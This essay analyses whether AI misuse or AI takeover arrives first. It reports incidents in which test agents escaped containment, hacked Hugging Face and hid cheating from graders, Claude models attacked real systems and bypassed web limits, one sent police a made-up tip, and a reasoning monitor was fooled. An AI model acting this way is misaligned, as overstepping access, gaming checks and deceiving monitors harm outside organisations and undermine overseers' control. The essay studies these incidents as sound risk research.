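OpenAI had missed several chances to stop its agents. In May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alarm led staff to agents using the software store to access other systems, but the staff decided not to stop the test. After the agents' activity crashed the store on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, the day before agents escaped by another route.

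Another alarm on July 19 finally led OpenAI to stop the test. The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen passwords, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. By July 23, it had shut down nearly all work involving the research model and closely related models, but it found and stopped one remaining version on July 29.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* treats the incident as a sign of how hard it is to contain powerful AI systems. That is fair, since the agents found previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI's timeline suggests that a more cautious company could have stopped the agents weeks earlier using the alarms OpenAI already had.

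The agents had several of the abilities a takeover would require, including hacking, persistence and cooperation between copies. They also tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. They had no known aim beyond passing the test. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could stop them by shutting down its own systems. A takeover would require an AI that could survive such a shutdown.

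### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

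In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package under a name that its fictional target would trust. It needed an email address to open an account on the public site that distributes software packages. It first tried to get a phone number so it could sign up for email, but it couldn't find the money to pay for one and eventually used a free email service instead. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the site's own security removed it.

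An AI skilled enough to attack a security company failed to pay for a phone number, which most people could do in minutes. The failure didn't stop it, because it found a method that needed neither money nor a phone. A long list of things an AI lacks may overstate its difficulties if it can often find a plan that doesn't need them.

Anthropic at first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. It revised that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the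 exercise, and no attempt to evade oversight or work with other agents.

A fourth incident, in January 2026, took place about four months after the espionage campaign. The recorded gap in hacking between attacks that people directed and attacks that nobody intended is therefore short. The comparison is imperfect, because a person had told the AI to hack something in the January case too, and only its choice of victim was unintended.

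On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases in which nobody had asked for hacking. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or a special key, and got around limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

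According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, the report describes ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it usually worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases.

These actions required little skill and, according to Anthropic, did minimal harm. They involved no long plan and no attempt to keep access to the websites. Anthropic notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cases matter mainly as evidence of a tendency to work around obstacles, which led to much greater harm when more capable agents had a hacking task and no safeguards.

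### What the records leave out

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, but not how common it is, because companies report only what they detect and choose to publish. For another study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned over a year for malicious hacking. It included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so people who gave up quickly or hid their activity well are probably underrepresented. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may never appear in any company's records.

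Which cases get recorded also depends on where companies look. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company could learn a lot about government scientists from that search, but almost nothing about a lone attacker in a country where anyone can open a Claude account.

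Even a precise count can mislead. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed came from six of its 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet. The one-in-five figure is therefore a better guide to how often that model takes such actions when it has the opportunity, at least in a hacking test without safeguards.

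We also can't compare the danger of misuse and takeover by counting the cases of each. People who misuse AI try to hide, while the unintended attacks happened in tests for which the companies had detailed records. So far the AI systems have also done little to hide from people. An AI that did hide would be harder to find, because it might delete records and its reasoning might mislead monitors. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

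None of the cases described here was a mass-casualty attack. Company records alone can't show whether AI has ever contributed to one, because the attacker might have used a model that no company was monitoring. Failed preparations are even easier to miss. If a company had a one-in-five chance of noticing each person who used its model to plan a mass killing, it would have a 33 percent chance of missing all of the first five.

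The harms in these records are also a poor guide to the likelihood of a catastrophe. Hackers can easily retry a failed attack and often learn within seconds whether it worked, whereas the Yemeni group had to build and launch a rocket to find out. Frequent data theft is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could carry out a biological attack or whether any AI could carry out a takeover.

In the table, access includes accounts, computers, equipment and entry to other people's systems.

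| Case | Goal | Plan | Technical work | Access | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | People set the stages, and AI planned most steps | Mostly AI | People supplied computers and tools, and AI broke into the targets | None needed |
| Yemeni rocket group | People | People | AI wrote much of the guidance software under people's direction | People | People |
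| Dating apps | People | People | AI held most conversations | People | Hired workers made video calls |
| Five biology cases | Scientists, with any harmful intent unknown | Scientists, with AI help | Scientists and AI | Scientists, their institutions and intermediaries | Scientists, where there was laboratory work |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI set a test, and AI chose to cheat | AI | AI | OpenAI supplied computers, and AI broke into other systems | None needed |
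| Mythos 5's software package | Anthropic set an exercise, and AI attacked real systems | AI | AI | A mistake left the internet open, and AI opened accounts | None needed |
| Actions reported in October 2026 | People set tasks, and AI exceeded its limits | AI | AI | People supplied web access, and AI got around some restrictions | None needed |

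## Forecasts and the dispute over which danger arrives first

None of the recorded cases came close to a mass-casualty attack or a takeover, so predictions about which will come first depend heavily on expert judgment. The most detailed predictions concern biological misuse.

### The yearly risk of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent.

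They then described 13 results that AI might achieve by early 2026 and asked how each would change the risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. The median expert thought the yearly risk would then be 1.5 percent. Over ten years, a constant yearly risk of 0.3 percent adds up to about 3 percent, and 1.5 percent adds up to about 14 percent.

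Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5 percent a year. Someone who expects a result in 2032 but is asked to imagine it in 2026 may also imagine that AI is advancing much faster in general, and raise the estimate for that reason. The experts may also have assumed that a model scoring so well on the test could coach a beginner through the real work. The Active Site trial, which ran a few months later, found no clear sign of that.

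The institute's follow-up survey supports a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question about 2028 to 77 forecasters before and after they learned the trial's results. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before, and it fell to 0.2 percent among the 65 who answered again afterward. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest left them unchanged.

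The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The question also covered accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak, so even an accurate forecast would overstate the risk from misuse.

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert would put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. Two safeguards together would lower it to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. First, AI companies would keep the parameters of leading models private and stop users from bypassing the models' refusals. Second, a law would require companies that make DNA to order to check customers and their orders.

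The world doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because anyone can download models that are only a few months behind the leading ones. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore an estimate of what the safeguards could achieve, and the risk with today's partial safeguards could be considerably higher.

### A comparison of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) covers a much wider range of dangers. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. They estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, rating only risks in which they had expertise. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse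 of democracy.

The table gives the average estimates for four of the risks. The first column of figures applies if companies and governments continue their existing practices, and the second applies if they also take cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Existing practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
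| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" had the highest probability, but this category doesn't show whether misuse or takeover is more likely, because it covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-replication whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. A better comparison is between misalignment and the category of weapons and cyberattacks, which people carry out deliberately. The probability for weapons and cyberattacks was about four percentage points higher, a small difference given that the 95 percent confidence interval for that category alone runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. The researchers also didn't ask which would come first, and a misaligned AI could cause $100 billion in losses without taking over.

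These estimates are far higher than the 0.3 percent a year that Williams and colleagues found, which adds up to 1.5 percent over five years. One reason is that a cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. Another is that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high estimates can pull upward. If nine experts say 1 percent and the tenth says 91 percent, the mean is 10 percent but the median is 1 percent.

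### Forecasts that were too slow

The experts who misjudged the virology test were among many who misjudged AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

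Todd was among those who underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

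Forecasters did better on AI's effects. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. It would therefore be a mistake to raise every estimate of AI risk because forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise. Their estimates of when a model could help an attacker, or act alone, are probably too late. Their estimates of how often people will carry out attacks may also be wrong, but Todd's review gives no reason to think they are too low.

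### Three views of what to worry about first

In his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, included large-scale destruction through misuse of AI, particularly in biology. He placed the control of autonomous systems in the long term because most AI systems at the time only talked with users.

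Amodei based the biology forecast on six months of work with biosecurity experts. They had found that AI models could fill in some of the difficult steps of producing a weapon, but only incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

That period ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic was taking precautions against this danger, but no published trial had shown that a model could provide everything a beginner lacked. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei may still have been right about the order of the dangers, but the interval between his medium and long terms was short, at least in hacking.

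People can accept Amodei's ordering of the dangers and still think takeover deserves more attention, mainly because its harm may be permanent. Survivors of even a terrible attack can find out what went wrong and prepare for the next one, but people who permanently lose control to AI might not get that chance.

Preparation time can also matter more than which danger arrives first. Suppose misuse is two years away and the defences against it take one year to build, while takeover is six years away and the research needed to prevent it takes eight. Even if the takeover research started today, it would finish two years too late, although takeover is the more distant danger.

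Another reason for giving takeover priority is that society has more ways to slow misuse. AI companies can refuse suspicious customers, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. The estimates that Williams and colleagues collected suggest that such measures would work well together. But checks on DNA orders don't prevent hacking, and no company can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The argument from permanence also applies to a dictator who uses AI to rule indefinitely, so it is a reason to worry about lasting control by either a person or an AI.

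The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the takeover scenario itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

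Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that new methods take a long time to come into wide use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly slow to give AI important work, which would keep a misaligned AI from getting much of the power it would need to take over.

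They think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, and want governments to make society more resilient. A model often can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack, but a DNA supplier can check who is ordering and where the package is going. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if AI is an ordinary technology.

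The slow spread of AI through the economy so far supports them, but it protects people more from takeover than from misuse. A hospital needs evidence, staff training and regulatory approval before it relies on a new AI system. Criminals need none of these, and the extortion group that stole data from more than 40 companies had already given its agents nearly all the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, so the incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells access to it. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view, because OpenAI could still shut that model down.

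### From a capable model to an attack

Once a company has a model that could help with an attack, an attacker still has to get a usable version and carry out the attack. A misaligned model doesn't have to be released to be dangerous, because it is already running on the company's computers.

Suppose a leading company first has a model good enough for misuse on some date. Let *L* be the access delay, from that date until an attacker has an equally good model that will cooperate. Let *E* be the time the attacker then needs to carry out the attack, and let *G* be the time from the same starting date until some company has a misaligned model capable of takeover. If that model acts as soon as it can, misuse comes first only if

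*L* + *E* < *G*

If an autonomous AI takeover requires every AI capability that misuse requires, *G* can't be negative, but it could still be too short for anyone to finish an attack.

The length of *L* depends on how the attacker gets the model. In his testimony, Amodei mentioned stealing one from a company's servers, modifying an open model or building one from scratch. An attacker who steals a new model could have it before the public does. An attacker could also wait for its release and try to defeat its safeguards, which may take hours or may not work.

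SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much this can depend on one company's work. SecureBio asked several versions of OpenAI's model for help evading screening. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. An early version without the separate filters OpenAI adds to the model rarely refused, and OpenAI fixed the problem after SecureBio reported it.

Attackers who can't get past such safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of the same ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its developer released the parameters on November 4. Several other major releases were roughly two to six months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026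 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months for long tasks.

The lag in hacking appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A model can also be slightly behind overall but far behind in a particular skill. By Raschka's measure, the earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

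There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to train the company's own open-weight model to help with biological threats as much as possible. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which was then about four months old. That comparison covers one developer's models and is more than a year old.

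### Two worked examples

The first example is a biological attack. Suppose the leading company uses its new model internally for two months before releasing it, and an equally good open-weight model follows four months after the release, in line with Epoch AI's average. *L* is then six months. Suppose *E* is twelve months, since the forecasters in the follow-up survey expected a complete procedure for making a virus to take beginners several months, and an attacker would also need time to set up a laboratory and recover from failures.

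The second is a large cyberattack. The company again keeps the model to itself for two months, but an open-weight equivalent appears seven months after that, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for hacking. The attack takes one month.

Nobody knows *G*, but the scenario AI 2027, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, gives a rough idea of its possible length. It described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *G* would then be about 36 months if takeover requires superintelligence and if a leading model first became good enough to coach a biological attacker in mid-2026, which no one has established. The table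 also shows the result if *G* were only 12 months.

| Attack | *L* | *E* | *L* + *E* | If *G* is 36 months | If *G* is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Misuse could come first by 18 months | Takeover could come first by 6 months |
| Cyber | 9 months | 1 month | 10 months | Misuse could come first by 26 months | Misuse could come first by 2 months |

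The biological attack is vulnerable to a short *G* because it takes so long to execute. Even if the attacker stole the model on the day the company finished it, the attack would take as long as the 12-month gap. Almost all of the cyberattack's delay comes from getting access to the model, so better security and safeguards could affect its timing more than the biological attack's.

The table assumes that an attacker is ready, but there may be none, or the first few may fail. In the biological example with a 36-month gap, the period in which misuse could happen first lasts 18 months. At a risk of 1.5 percent a year, the chance of a human-caused epidemic in that period is about 2 percent. The Delphi estimate of 21 percent over five years, which covers cyberattacks and weapons of every kind, would imply about 7 percent. On these numbers, takeover will most likely become possible before anyone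 has committed a catastrophic act of misuse.

Even then, takeover might not follow, because the leading models might all lack harmful aims, or a model with one might need years to prepare in secret. If the preparation takes *D* months, misuse comes first when *L* + *E* is less than *G* + *D*. With two years of preparation, misuse would come first in all four cases in the table. A takeover that happened entirely on computers might take much less time.

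### What could shorten the gap

AI that speeds up AI research is the main thing that could shorten *G*. If takeover is 36 months away at the present pace and AI doubles that pace from the start, *G* falls to 18 months, exactly the time the biological attacker needs. With any larger speedup, takeover would come first.

Faster research might not shorten the attacker's side of the inequality as much. Developers of open-weight models could also use AI, which might shorten *L*. But better advice doesn't make cells grow faster, so it would reduce *E* only by preventing mistakes.

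Underestimating progress has a similar effect. Suppose forecasters expect misuse to become possible in three years and takeover in seven, but AI reaches both points in half the time. Misuse then becomes possible in one and a half years and takeover in three and a half, so the gap between them shrinks from four years to two. Todd's findings are therefore a reason to expect a shorter *G* as well as earlier dates.

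There are also reasons to expect that an AI takeover will take longer to become possible. Epoch AI's test suggests that models can't yet invent good training methods on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay superintelligence unless AI's own contribution made up for the slowdown. But a preliminary update from July 2026 put progress at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, up from 65 percent. An AI might also be able to take over without being superintelligent, as in Karnofsky's scenario, which involves many copies of a human-level AI.

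Better safeguards can change which danger arrives first without making either worse. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that undoing the removal of dangerous material from a model's training data often takes much more computing power than undoing safeguards added afterwards. If filtering added a year to *L* in the biological example, *L* + *E* would rise to 30 months. That delay would be a good outcome, and it would be the only reason misuse became less likely to come first.

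### Whether an early disaster would help

If misuse comes first, it might frighten governments into taking precautions that also reduce the risk of takeover. Protecting models from theft, for example, makes it harder for a terrorist to steal one and for a misaligned model to copy itself out. The experts in the Delphi study seem to expect such overlap. They thought cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and from misalignment by eight.

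Amodei made a milder version of this argument in 2023. He thought long-term risks were too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, and that dealing with more immediate ones would be good practice. Companies and governments can get this practice without a disaster, by learning to test models and respond to incidents while the harm is still small.

However, governments often respond to the particular cause of a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, such as automatic pauses. After a biological attack by someone with an AI adviser, governments would likewise have reason to check DNA orders and limit open-weight models. Neither measure would do much to stop a misaligned model inside the company that built it.

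Some responses to misuse could increase the risk of takeover. A frightened government might restrict the most capable models to a few companies and its own security services. This would make misuse by terrorists harder, but fewer outsiders could examine the models, and the people who controlled them could seize power more easily. A government that blamed a foreign state for the misuse might also put AI in charge of more weapons, or rush to build stronger models than its rival.

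People might not even learn that AI had played a part, because investigators might find only the pathogen.

The figures in the biological example also imply a 93 to 98 percent chance that no such disaster would happen in the 18 months before takeover became possible. A government that waited for such a disaster before taking precautions would therefore probably act too late.
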